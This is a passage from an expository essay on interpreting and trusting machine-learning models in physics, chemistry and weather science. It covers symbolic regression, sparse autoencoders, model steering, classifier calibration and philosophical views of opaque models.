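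Training determined $\mathbf f$ and the masses together. Lemos and colleagues then used symbolic regression to replace $\mathbf f$ with a formula. The user of a symbolic regression program chooses the building blocks, here the masses, the separation and the four operations of arithmetic. The program combines them into simple formulas, keeps those that fit best, alters or recombines parts of them, and repeats. It cannot improve a formula in small steps, as one improves a network's weights, because there is nothing halfway between a plus sign and a multiplication sign. The number of candidates also grows quickly with length, and ten symbols already make ten billion strings of length ten. Lemos and colleagues therefore trained a network first, which is an efficient way to fit decades of orbits, and then had to search only for a formula that matched one part of it, $\mathbf f$.

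Their program, PySR, tested more than a hundred million formulas against 500 outputs of the trained $\mathbf f$. It scored each formula by how much accuracy it gained over a simpler one, relative to the added complexity. The highest score went to

$$\mathbf F=-\,\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf r,$$

which is Newton's law. The formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network from which it came, whose predictions began to drift after several months. When Lemos and colleagues put the formula in place of $\mathbf f$ and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the motion of any other, such as the smallest moons.

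Symbolic regression does not always have a single right answer. Lemos and colleagues note that one could measure accuracy, complexity and their trade-off in other ways. They treat PySR's output as a list of candidates for further tests and do not claim that it finds a uniquely perfect equation.

Data from a narrow range can also fail to show which formula is right. The Earth's distance from the sun varies only between 0.983 and 1.017 times its average. Within that range, $1/r^2$ and $3-2r$ differ by less than 0.1 per cent, and they are about equally simple, so someone with slightly noisy data on the Earth alone could easily choose $3-2r$ by mistake. At Neptune's distance of about 30, that formula would give a force of −57, a strong repulsion, instead of about 0.001.

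The laws a search finds also depend on which functions it can use. The false laws that Vafa and colleagues found contain sines and cosines because their search allowed those functions, whereas the search by Lemos and colleagues did not.

Lemos and colleagues stress that they could not have recovered the law of gravity without the assumptions they built in. These included Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, which they encouraged by rotating the data at random during training. The network had to learn only the masses and the form of the force. The result is strong evidence that a network can learn a law when it has a designated place for it, but little evidence about whether a general-purpose transformer would develop such a place by itself. Even if one did, it would have to meet further conditions before philosophers agreed that it explained gravity.

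### Sparse autoencoders and a weather model

Most networks have no part reserved for force or any other concept. To separate concepts that are mixed together in a network's units, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns, called features. If $\mathbf v$ is the list of numbers that a layer produces, the autoencoder approximates it as

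$$\mathbf v\approx W\boldsymbol\alpha+\mathbf b,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the features, $\boldsymbol\alpha$ gives the strength of each, and $\mathbf b$ is a constant. There are usually many more features than numbers in $\mathbf v$, but only a few may be active at once. The autoencoder learns $W$ by trying to reproduce $\mathbf v$, without any labels.

Suppose a weather model has two units and represents a storm as (1, 0), sea ice as (0, 1) and desert heat as (0.7, 0.7). Each unit responds to heat and one other thing, so neither has a clear meaning, but the three directions do. The activity (1.4, 1.4) could be heat at strength 2, or a storm and sea ice at strength 1.4 each. A sparse autoencoder will tend to interpret this as heat because that requires only one feature. This is usually sensible, but it is an assumption about the network and would be wrong if the storm and the ice had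 occurred together.

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied the method to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting model trained on 40 years of past weather. GraphCast describes the weather at each of about 41,000 points on the globe with 512 internal numbers. MacMillan and Ouellette took these numbers from the middle of the calculation and rewrote them in terms of 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at any point.

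Some features followed the daily cycle of heating over deserts or rain forests. Others corresponded to tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. Two features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette think GraphCast infers it, but they caution that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so a feature for another seasonal change near the poles might track it almost as well.

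Other features followed GraphCast's computational grid and had no apparent connection with the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features showed daily and yearly cycles too, but these come from the input weather data, so the cycles alone are not evidence of learning. However, the untrained copy's features mostly marked particular regions and looked much less like weather systems than the trained network's features did.

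For cyclones, the researchers could compare the features with hand-labeled maps of the storms. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is high only if a feature is active at most points inside cyclones and at few points elsewhere. The best feature scored 0.48 out of 1, and the best single unit scored 0.01. Points outside cyclones outnumbered those inside by about 10,000 to 1, so 0.48 is far better than chance, although the feature is an imperfect detector.

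To find out whether GraphCast uses the feature, the researchers raised or lowered its strength by 5, 10 or 50 per cent at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. Strengthening the feature produced a stronger hurricane, and weakening it produced a weaker one. The storm kept roughly the same path in every case except the 50 per cent increase, which made it grow without limit.

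The researchers also checked whether the altered storms obeyed known physics. In a hurricane, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards approximately balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces,

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{v^2}{r}+fv.$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the speed of the circling wind, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a number that depends on latitude. Moderate changes to the feature altered wind and pressure together in a way that preserved this balance. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether this consistency comes from the feature itself or from later layers of GraphCast correcting the disturbance. In either case, GraphCast has learned how wind and pressure are related in a hurricane, at least for storms not too different from those in its training data.

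### Magnetisation in neural quantum states

GraphCast's internal patterns may reflect regularities in its training data. A neural quantum state, a network that represents the wavefunction of many interacting particles, is a useful comparison because it has no outside training data. For a chain of 40 spins, each pointing up or down, the wavefunction has one value for each of the $2^{40}$ possible arrangements, more than a trillion in all. The network takes any arrangement and returns its value. Physicists train it by adjusting its weights until the energy is as low as possible, much as a quantum-chemical program adjusts orbitals.

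In *Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States*, Qi and Earls (2026) trained transformers in this way on a standard model of a magnet and applied sparse autoencoders to the last layer. One feature correlated at 0.99 with the magnetisation, the average direction of the spins. In a different phase of the magnet, another feature correlated at −0.97 with a measure of whether spins half a chain apart point the same way. They found similar features in a two-dimensional magnet and in a chain that changed over time. A network with random weights had no such features.

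These correlations are higher than any in GraphCast, but the one with magnetisation may be less impressive than it looks. Qi and Earls averaged each feature over all the sites in the chain, so a feature that only recorded whether an individual spin pointed up would automatically track the magnetisation. The correlation with distant spins is more informative because it depends on products of spins. Qi and Earls do not claim that each feature corresponds to exactly one physical quantity.

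When the researchers strengthened or weakened a feature, the matching quantity changed smoothly while the energy changed by less than 0.02 per cent. They take the small change in energy as a sign that the intervention was well targeted. However, training had already brought the energy close to its minimum, where small changes to the wavefunction hardly affect it. A change of about 1 per cent in the wavefunction typically changes the energy by about 0.01 per cent, but can change the magnetisation by about 1 per cent. We would therefore expect many small interventions to leave the energy nearly unchanged, whether or not they were well targeted. The experiments do show that the features affect the predicted quantities.

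### Steering fluid flows

Interventions can also correct a model's mistakes. When a fluid flows past a cylinder, vortices break away from alternating sides. A surrogate may predict the right vortices but gradually fall behind the real flow. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) tried to correct such delays without retraining the surrogate. Scaling a feature or fixing its value, as researchers often do with language models, had no effect or made the predictions much worse.

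The reason is that an oscillation needs two numbers, like the sine and cosine of an angle. Multiplying one of them by 2 distorts the oscillation. Hu and colleagues instead looked for pairs of features that were a quarter of a cycle apart and rotated them together:

$$c'=c\cos\varphi-s\sin\varphi,\qquad s'=c\sin\varphi+s\cos\varphi.$$

If $c=1$ and $s=0$, a rotation by 90 degrees gives $c'=0$ and $s'=1$, which moves the oscillation forward by a quarter of a cycle without changing its strength. With features from a sparse autoencoder, rotation reduced the mean squared error against the surrogate's own time-shifted prediction by 26.1 per cent. The reduction was 16.0 per cent with principal components, which are the directions in which the activity varies most, and 4.1 per cent with the surrogate's original internal numbers. The test therefore measured control over the surrogate, not agreement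 with a real flow. The results suggest that sparse features separate the oscillation from the rest of the flow better than the other two do. An engineer can use this separation without knowing whether the features match anything in fluid dynamics.

Two groups have reached different conclusions about Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on simulations of fluids, plasmas, sound waves and astrophysical events. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (*Physics Steering*, 2025) studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up into vortices. They averaged Walrus's internal activity over simulations with vortices and subtracted the average over simulations without them. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference at each step of a new prediction.

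Subtracting the difference made vortices fade into smooth flow, and adding it to a smooth flow produced vortices. The fading might have happened only because Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, so suppressing its activity could freeze the flow in its smooth initial state, but freezing cannot explain the new vortices. Fear and colleagues found similar directions for diffusion and speed. The diffusion direction blurred or sharpened the boundary between the fluids, and the speed direction made a vortex form earlier or later.

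The directions also worked in other systems. In a simulation of colliding gases, the vortex direction produced more rotation along the shock fronts, where a physicist would expect it. In a chemical reaction with no flowing fluid, the same direction turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation, and see the results as a reason to be more confident that such models learn genuine physical principles.

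Fear and colleagues are more cautious about whether the altered flows are physically possible. In some experiments they kept the spatial pattern of the difference, so they were adding something like a picture of a vortex. Subtracting it should have flattened the pressure field but instead swapped high and low pressure. When they averaged the difference over space first, the pressure behaved more plausibly, but the vortices were smaller and less well formed. Flows that were far from forming vortices needed such a strong push that the pressure and velocity became completely distorted. The researchers do not know whether Walrus simulates a valid disturbance, follows altered but consistent laws, or merely makes the output look more like a vortex.

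Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, studied the same kind of flow with a sparse autoencoder and found less orderly results. They decomposed the activity of a middle layer of Walrus into 22,528 features and compared each with enstrophy, the square of the fluid's local rotation added up over the whole flow. In their main simulation, the best-matching feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time.

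To judge whether a feature's correlation with enstrophy was significant, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values at random 100 times. Only 1 per cent of correlations with the shuffled values exceeded 0.30. With the real values, about 10 per cent of the features, or well over a thousand, exceeded it (6 per cent according to another passage of the paper). They conclude that a correlation with enstrophy is not enough to pick out the features that matter. The threshold may also be too low. Enstrophy changes smoothly during a simulation, and shuffling destroys that smoothness, so any feature that drifts steadily could exceed the threshold for reasons unrelated to rotation. For the rate at which enstrophy changes, the best correlation was only 0.50 and the threshold was 0.48.

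The features were also unstable. Early in two simulations with different settings, the same features were active in similar places. This similarity later disappeared, and a feature that had marked one side of a vortex could change its behaviour completely from one moment to the next. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cannot tell whether the instability comes from Walrus or from their method, which covered only one layer.

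The two studies are compatible. Fear and colleagues chose the contrast between flows with and without vortices in advance, and the resulting direction may combine hundreds of features that mean little individually. They also intervened in the last block before Walrus converts its activity into an output. Any model that can produce a vortex must have activity at that point that generates it, whether or not the model has learned why vortices form. The steering results are therefore better evidence about how Walrus represents its output than about how it calculates the flow.

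The transfer between systems is more surprising, because a model could predict shear flow without using a direction that also produces spirals in a chemical reaction. But all of these systems come from the collection of simulations that supplied most of Walrus's training data. The experiments show that Walrus represents different systems in partly the same way, but they don't show that it can apply what it has learned to a new problem. A test like that of Vafa and colleagues would be to fine-tune Walrus on a few values of enstrophy and check whether its predictions for other flows depend on the rotation of the fluid.

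## Must a model be interpretable before its predictions can be trusted?

Meteorologists can measure GraphCast's accuracy by comparing its forecasts with the weather that follows, without knowing what its internal numbers represent. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether past accuracy is reason enough to trust the next forecast. Some argue that nobody can know where a model will fail without seeing how it works. Others reply that testing can establish a model's reliability, as it does for a scientific instrument.

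### What a readable model reveals about its errors

Gambhir and colleagues argue that trusting a model means understanding its uncertainties, and that all of them shrink as the model becomes more interpretable. They illustrate this with Newton's law of gravity. An astronomer who uses the wrong value for the gravitational constant will still correctly predict stable orbits, because these follow from the form of the law. Anyone who reads the formula can also see that the force grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, and will avoid using it there. A neural network usually returns an answer for any input, and a user cannot tell from its weights which answers lie outside its range.

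Their list of uncertainties also includes inductive bias. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, which suit most data sets but not all. A readable model makes such tendencies easier to spot. In the earlier example of two molecular descriptors that are equal in every training molecule, a chemist who can read the formula $2a$ knows that the model does not use $b$, and can ask whether $b$ matters. A chemist using a neural network might not notice the problem until the network mispredicted a molecule whose descriptors differ.

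The other items on the list are more about how people use a model. One is whether colleagues given little documentation can work out what the model does. Another is what anyone would do differently after interpreting it. Gambhir and colleagues recommend deciding this in advance, much as experimenters fix their analysis before they look at the result. A surprising attribution could mean a fault or a discovery, and scientists without a plan can easily convince themselves of the interpretation they prefer.

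Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, whereas a readable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. In a 2020 talk, Rudin added that they can end up more accurate, because people who understand a model can find and correct its mistakes.

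Gambhir and colleagues describe a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions that a model can represent. This need not mean a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, because a wider range improves accuracy only if the true relationship is too complicated for the simpler model. Researchers often don't know whether it is until they have tried both models.

Some chemists are trying to make complicated models easier to check by changing what they predict. Many reaction predictors learn from patents and go straight from the starting materials to the products. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Polar Mechanistic Reaction Prediction* (2025) points out that organic chemists instead reason step by step, drawing arrows to show how electrons move. If a model predicts these steps, a chemist can reject an impossible one even when the final product looks plausible,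 though the network that proposes the steps may still be opaque.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

The question of trust arose for simulators before it did for neural networks, because nobody can check every step of a program that performs billions of operations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that is relevant to the result, and essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for them to know. Durán and Formanek (2018) note in *Grounds for Trust* that if justified belief in a result required checking every step, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their simulation results.

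Their alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge by Alvin Goldman. It holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
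- Robustness analysis compares models with different structures. If they all give the same result, it is less likely to be an artefact of one model's simplifications.
- The history of a method shows where it has succeeded and failed.
- Experts contribute their knowledge of the subject and of the program. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak evidence by itself.

Any of these can mislead. Agreement between models, for example, is weak evidence if developers tuned them to the same data, as they did with most of the event generators that agreed about quark jets. The components and tests must also be reliable, since a faulty random-number generator can spoil an otherwise sound simulation. Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting each of them, and admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

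*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and compares an algorithm to a microscope. Scientists trust a microscope because its design applies the laws of optics, its users know how to interpret what they see, and a community of experts can judge the resulting claims. For an algorithm, the corresponding evidence includes its technical performance, how well its developers built in the concepts and theories of the field, and whether its results survive debate and attempts at replication.

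Durán describes all this evidence as external to the algorithm, but the line between external and internal evidence is not sharp. For example, a chemist may trust a machine-learned potential partly because its developers designed it so that a molecule's energy cannot change when the molecule rotates. That chemist is relying on knowledge of how the potential works, though not of its weights. Gambhir and colleagues count probing a model's response to noise and to limiting cases as a way of interpreting it. They also accept that a surrogate can remain largely a black box if it reproduces the original accurately and scientists have established where it works. In practice, the two sides would ask for many of the same tests.

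Beisbart thinks AlphaFold 2's record justifies believing that its next prediction will be at least an excellent approximation. Koskinen raises an objection to relying on such models in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. According to a widespread view, scientists may rely on work they do not understand if they can trust a colleague who does, but there may be no colleague who understands a neural network. *Of opaque oracles* uses AlphaFold 2 to argue that nobody has to understand everything the network has learned, provided that trustworthy researchers have tested it properly for the purpose at hand.

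### What a test set can miss

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, rejects the comparison between trained networks and instruments. A mercury thermometer works through a known physical process, and a simulator carries out a procedure based on theory. Scientists know of no comparable process or theory behind a trained network's output, so they tend to base their trust on its accuracy on examples held back from training. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but argues that this accuracy is not enough to justify it. Equally accurate networks can behave differently in use. In many fields, extreme events are also much more common than they would be under a normal distribution, so even a large test set may contain few of the cases that matter.

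Even without extreme events, a test with no serious errors only puts a rough upper limit on a model's error rate. Suppose a machine-learned potential makes no serious error on $n$ independent test structures. If its true rate of serious errors is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$, which stays above 5 per cent for any $p$ up to about $3/n$. A potential that makes no serious error on 10,000 structures could therefore still plausibly have an error rate of 3 in 10,000. A one-nanosecond simulation with one-femtosecond steps evaluates the potential a million times, so at that rate it would include about 300 serious errors, any one of which might break the molecule apart.

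This calculation also assumes that the test structures resemble those in the simulation, but the simulation may drift into structures that nobody tested. *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry* warns that a badly chosen test set can make a model's errors look larger or, more often, smaller than they will be in use. One remedy is to test the model as people will use it. Esders and colleagues identified unstable potentials by running simulations, and some of these had force errors as low as those of stable potentials.

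A model can also pass a test that has little to do with the claim it is used to support. Durán discusses a network that Wu and Zhang used in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, where 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this did not justify any belief about who was a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the method had no connection to what researchers know about either.

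### Correcting a classifier without explaining it

Particle physicists can get correct results from a classifier that they cannot explain, even if its performance in simulation is misleading. Suppose a classifier selects signal events, the collisions that produce a certain particle. In simulation, it keeps 80 per cent of them. The physicists then try it on a control sample, a set of real events that they have identified as signal without using the classifier, and it keeps only 72 per cent. In the main data set, after they subtract the background, it has selected 720 signal events. The number produced is the number selected divided by the efficiency, the fraction of signal events that the classifier keeps:

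$$\frac{720}{0.80}=900,\qquad \frac{720}{0.72}=1000 .$$

Relying on the simulation would make the result 10 per cent too low. Using the measured efficiency corrects this, even though nobody knows why the classifier does worse on real events. If the control sample contained 10,000 events, its limited size would cause an uncertainty of only about 6 events in the total of 1,000. Random variation in the 720 selected events causes a larger uncertainty, about 37 events.

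The correction is only as good as the control sample. The events in it must really be signal, and the method that identified them must not favour events that the classifier finds easy. They must also resemble the signal events in the main data set in every respect that affects the classifier. Suppose the classifier keeps 64 per cent of low-momentum events and 80 per cent of high-momentum ones, and the control sample contains equal numbers of each. The average is 72 per cent. If only a fifth of the signal events in the main data set have low momentum, the correct efficiency is

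$$0.2\times0.64+0.8\times0.80=0.768,$$

and the number produced is about 938 instead of 1,000.

Physicists can avoid this mistake by measuring the efficiency separately for each range of momentum, but only if they know that momentum matters. If the classifier also responds to a property that they haven't considered, and that property differs between the samples, the result will be wrong. Interpreting the classifier may help them identify such properties, and so may dividing the control sample in other ways. A particle that nobody has observed has no control sample of its own, so physicists have to rely on simulation or on a known particle that behaves similarly.

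Gambhir and colleagues write that jet taggers must be interpretable and explainable before physicists can validate and calibrate them. But the example suggests that, for calibration, physicists need to know which properties of an event change the efficiency, not how the network combines its inputs. Gambhir and colleagues also note that tagging is usually just one step towards measuring a physical quantity, and that much of a better tagger's advantage disappears by the end of the analysis. Using a simpler tagger might therefore make the final result only slightly worse.

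### Results with independent support

Scientists sometimes use a network only to suggest what to investigate. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) distinguishes the context of discovery, in which scientists look for promising ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is right. Opacity does little harm in discovery, because scientists do not use the network's output as evidence for the final claim.

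One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, and trained a network to predict an algebraic property from geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so a connection seemed likely. The mathematicians then used gradients to identify the three most important geometric quantities, and used these to formulate a conjecture. They revised it after finding counterexamples, and proved the new version. The proof does not depend on the network. Duede accepts that using gradients could be called interpretation, but points out that the mathematicians could have found the same quantities by searching through combinations of inputs.

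Support is rarely so conclusive outside mathematics. Duede's other example is a network from 2018 that predicted where an earthquake's aftershocks would occur. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers found that three known physical quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede thinks the revised theory is justified by its own predictions and its agreement with established physics. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a logistic regression with two fitted parameters predicted the aftershocks as well as the network. This supports Rudin's view that an opaque model is often unnecessary.

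Duede's argument does not apply when the network's output is itself the finding, as in Duede's example of protein structure prediction. Weather forecasts and energies calculated by a surrogate are often used this way too. Scientists who rely on such outputs need some other evidence that the outputs are correct, and Duede thinks they will usually need to understand how the network works. Reliabilists would accept sufficiently good tests instead.

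### How researchers found three failures

The Molecular Transformer predicts the products of a chemical reaction by translating the reactants, written as strings of text, into products written the same way. Schwaller, Laino and colleagues (2018) reported in *Molecular Transformer* that its first answer was correct more than 90 per cent of the time on a common benchmark. Its uncertainty score was 89 per cent accurate at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

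Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021), in *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, used attribution to trace predictions to parts of the reacting molecules and to reactions in the training data. They found that some correct predictions depended on biases in the data. They call these "Clever Hans" predictions, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people.

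Suppose that in nearly all the training examples of some reaction, a new group attaches to a benzene ring directly opposite the group already there. A model could then ignore the existing group, even if that group determines where the new one attaches, and still predict most reactions correctly in a test set with the same bias, so the test would not reveal the mistake. Kovács and colleagues' explanations therefore led them to also construct a less biased data set, which provided a better test.

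Stress testing exposed a failure in networks that predict how a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, binds to a protein. In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the binding sites of proteins and gave the new sequences to AlphaFold 3 and similar networks. They replaced the amino acids at the site with glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold a ligand, in one test and with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should leave little room, in another. The networks often still placed the ligand in its original position. They had apparently learned more about where such ligands usually bind than about what makes them bind.

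Masters and colleagues found this without looking inside the networks. An ordinary benchmark of known complexes could not have revealed it, because the ligand binds in every one. But their test does not identify which features of the protein the networks relied on, and the expected answers came from chemical reasoning, not from experiments on the altered proteins.

Cosmologists found a similar weakness by testing networks on a different simulator. The CAMELS project contains thousands of simulations of the universe, made with several programs that model the effects of stars and black holes differently. In 2022, Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues reported that networks trained on galaxies from one program could estimate the universe's matter density to about 10 per cent from the properties of a single galaxy. The networks failed on galaxies from another program. Testing them on held-back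 galaxies from the first program could not reveal this, because those galaxies were simulated with the same assumptions about stars and black holes as the training data. The failure does not show which program is closer to nature, but it is a good reason not to apply the networks to real galaxies yet.

These cases are too few to show which approach finds more faults. A stress test works only if someone thinks of the right thing to change, and an explanation can be wrong about the model. Combining the two is probably better than relying on either alone. McCloskey and colleagues did this when they used attributions to decide where to alter a molecule.

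### The cost of an error

The amount of evidence needed depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, compares two image classifiers that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles, and doctors already had good evidence that appearance helps tell them apart. The developers of the other tried to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and wanted to use the results to support a theory of its origins. The supposed link between sexual orientation and facial structure was scientifically controversial, and people had used similar theories to justify discrimination.

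Sullivan argues that accepting the second model as an explanation requires more outside evidence connecting it to the phenomenon. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Accepting the model also requires a more detailed and better verified account of what it relies on. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that the model depended heavily on features such as makeup and hairstyle, so it was poor evidence about the structure of faces. The maps helped to discredit a claim, which is easier than establishing one because a single irrelevant feature can be enough to undermine it.

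Sullivan's argument concerns models used to explain and understand phenomena. She leaves open whether people need more transparency when they only act on a model's output, and suggests in a footnote that they may need less in some high-stakes settings. Rudin would insist on a readable model in such settings, whereas Durán and Formanek would ask whether the process is reliable.

In chemistry, how much an error matters depends on what people do with the prediction. A network that suggests which compounds to make can be wrong nine times out of ten and still save work, because chemists will test each compound anyway. A company that wanted to use a network instead of a laboratory test to decide whether a drug blocks the heart's potassium channel would need much stronger evidence, which measurements on many similar compounds could provide. If no similar compounds have been measured, checking which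 parts of the molecule the network relies on may be one of the few ways to spot a mistake before anyone takes the drug.

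## When does an explanation of a model tell us something about nature?

A chemist can use a well-tested network to reject a drug that is likely to disturb the heart without knowing why the drug is dangerous. To learn why with the network's help, the chemist needs more than a correct prediction and a correct account of how the network made it. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed. In his October 2026 entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Beisbart lists how AI can contribute to understanding among the questions still to be answered, and says that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established field.

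### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that a model's opacity does not in itself prevent scientists from using it to understand a phenomenon. She starts with an easily understood model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins ended up segregated. This shows that a city could become segregated even if its residents wanted only 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like themselves.

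Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation would have to show that real cities became segregated in this way, and researchers found limited evidence for that only many years later. Until then, no evidence connected the model to real cities, a problem called link uncertainty. Studying the coins' movements more closely would not have reduced this uncertainty.

Sullivan adds that people can safely ignore much of how a program works. If a climate model needs the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 7, a programmer can code the calculation in several ways. All of them give 5,040, and a climate scientist need not know which one the programmer chose. She concedes that people can understand little from a program if they know only its inputs and outputs. But she thinks neural networks are less opaque than that, because developers know how they trained and tested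 the networks and can check roughly which inputs matter.

She supports this by comparing three networks that she considers equally opaque. Two are from the previous section: the mole classifier, which had strong evidence behind it, and the face classifier, which had weak evidence. The third, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict which of 78 medical problems a patient would develop. It was more accurate than its rivals but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient was tested does little to help predict the disease. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests. She places it between the other two, as a source of hypotheses about disease that still need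 evidence.

The comparison supports her claim that link uncertainty matters. It is weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because the three networks were equally opaque, so the comparison did not test how varying opacity affects the result.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart raised a more basic objection, which Buijsman and Durán (2024) describe in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. Schelling wrote the rule that moves his coins, so researchers can look for evidence that people follow it, but a trained network does not come with a stated rule. Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can provide "objectual" understanding, which means grasping connections within a subject, even if they are purely statistical. A chemist who knows that hexamethylethane is more stable than n-octane, and that branching often goes with stability, has some objectual understanding of octanes.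 But they argue that Sullivan's claim fails for explanatory understanding, which means knowing why. They also object that Deep Patient shows how one model can predict many diseases, which is a fact about modelling and does not explain the diseases.

Sullivan's later position is closer to theirs. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to other critics, she says that most machine-learned models provide only how-possibly explanations, which researchers have to test by other means. One of her examples is a network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, but their risk was low because of how hospitals already treated them. The association was real, but a doctor who treated these patients less urgently because of it would have endangered them.

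This example suggests that knowledge of the model and evidence for the link are hard to separate. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the association. To find the problem, someone has to notice that the network associates asthma with better outcomes, and then learn from doctors why.

### Does the network contain an explanation?

At an altitude of 3,000 metres, water boils at about 90 °C. A liquid boils when the pressure of its vapour equals the pressure of the surrounding air, and air pressure is lower at high altitude. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart sets out what it takes to understand why something like this happens:

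- There must be an explanation, which is an argument that leads to the fact in question. It must contain something explanatory, such as a law, a cause or a mechanism, and no irrelevant information.
- The explanation must be correct, or at least agree with the data in its central respects.
- The person must accept it.
- The person must be able to reason with it, for instance to work out that water boils above 100 °C in a pressure cooker.
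- The person must have good reasons for accepting it.

Beisbart keeps these conditions general so that they fit most theories of explanation. He then applies them to what he calls the simple setting, in which someone trains a network with little knowledge of the subject and uses it to make a prediction. Suppose a network learns from examples to predict the boiling temperature from the altitude, and outputs 90 for 3,000 metres. In Beisbart's reconstruction, the prediction corresponds to an argument:

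- (i) The altitude is 3,000 metres.
- (d) The boiling temperature depends on the altitude in the way that the network's function $f$ specifies.
- (r) Therefore the water boils at $f(3000)=90$ °C.

If $f$ is accurate, this is a good argument for believing the prediction. But premise (d) only restates what the network computes. The network might calculate the air pressure from the altitude and then the boiling temperature from the pressure, in which case (d) can be split into assumptions that explain the result. Or it might just have fitted a smooth curve to the examples. Someone who has only trained and run the network cannot tell which it did, because both calculations give 90. Beisbart's main claim is that scientists typically do not know whether a network contains an explanation.

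The remaining conditions also fail, because nobody can accept or reason with an explanation that they cannot state. At most, they can believe that the network contains one. They can run the network for other altitudes, but it would not help with the pressure cooker, which changes the pressure but not the altitude. Beisbart also thinks that if a person needs the computer for every inference, any understanding belongs to the person and the computer together.

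A simulator can be as hard to follow as a neural network and still meet the first condition. Programmers build the equations of fluid flow into a weather simulator, and the same equations explain many other flows. Beisbart therefore denies that opacity in Humphreys's sense is the real obstacle. The obstacle is that scientists lack a description of the network's calculation in terms of the weather. An event generator also contains explanations in this sense, although for hadronisation it is unclear whether the string model, the cluster model or neither is correct.

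Beisbart has no objection in principle to inferring that a network has captured a law if it succeeds across an extremely broad range of cases, but he considers present networks too narrow. Some, such as Walrus, are becoming broader. But the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted them almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. Lemos and colleagues did find Newton's law in a network, but Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out" because they had built so much of mechanics into the network.

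His argument is convincing for the simple setting, but that setting is narrow, because scientists who want to understand a phenomenon seldom stop after one prediction.

### Changing the inputs to look for causes

Beisbart accepts that scientists can learn explanatory facts by running a model repeatedly with different inputs. In one of his examples, Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger studied a random forest trained on the Earth's surface temperature and on the factors that alter the energy balance of the atmosphere. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included the human contribution. In another, cosmologists trained a network to imitate simulations of the universe. They can run the network with many settings to find those that produce the observed distribution of matter.

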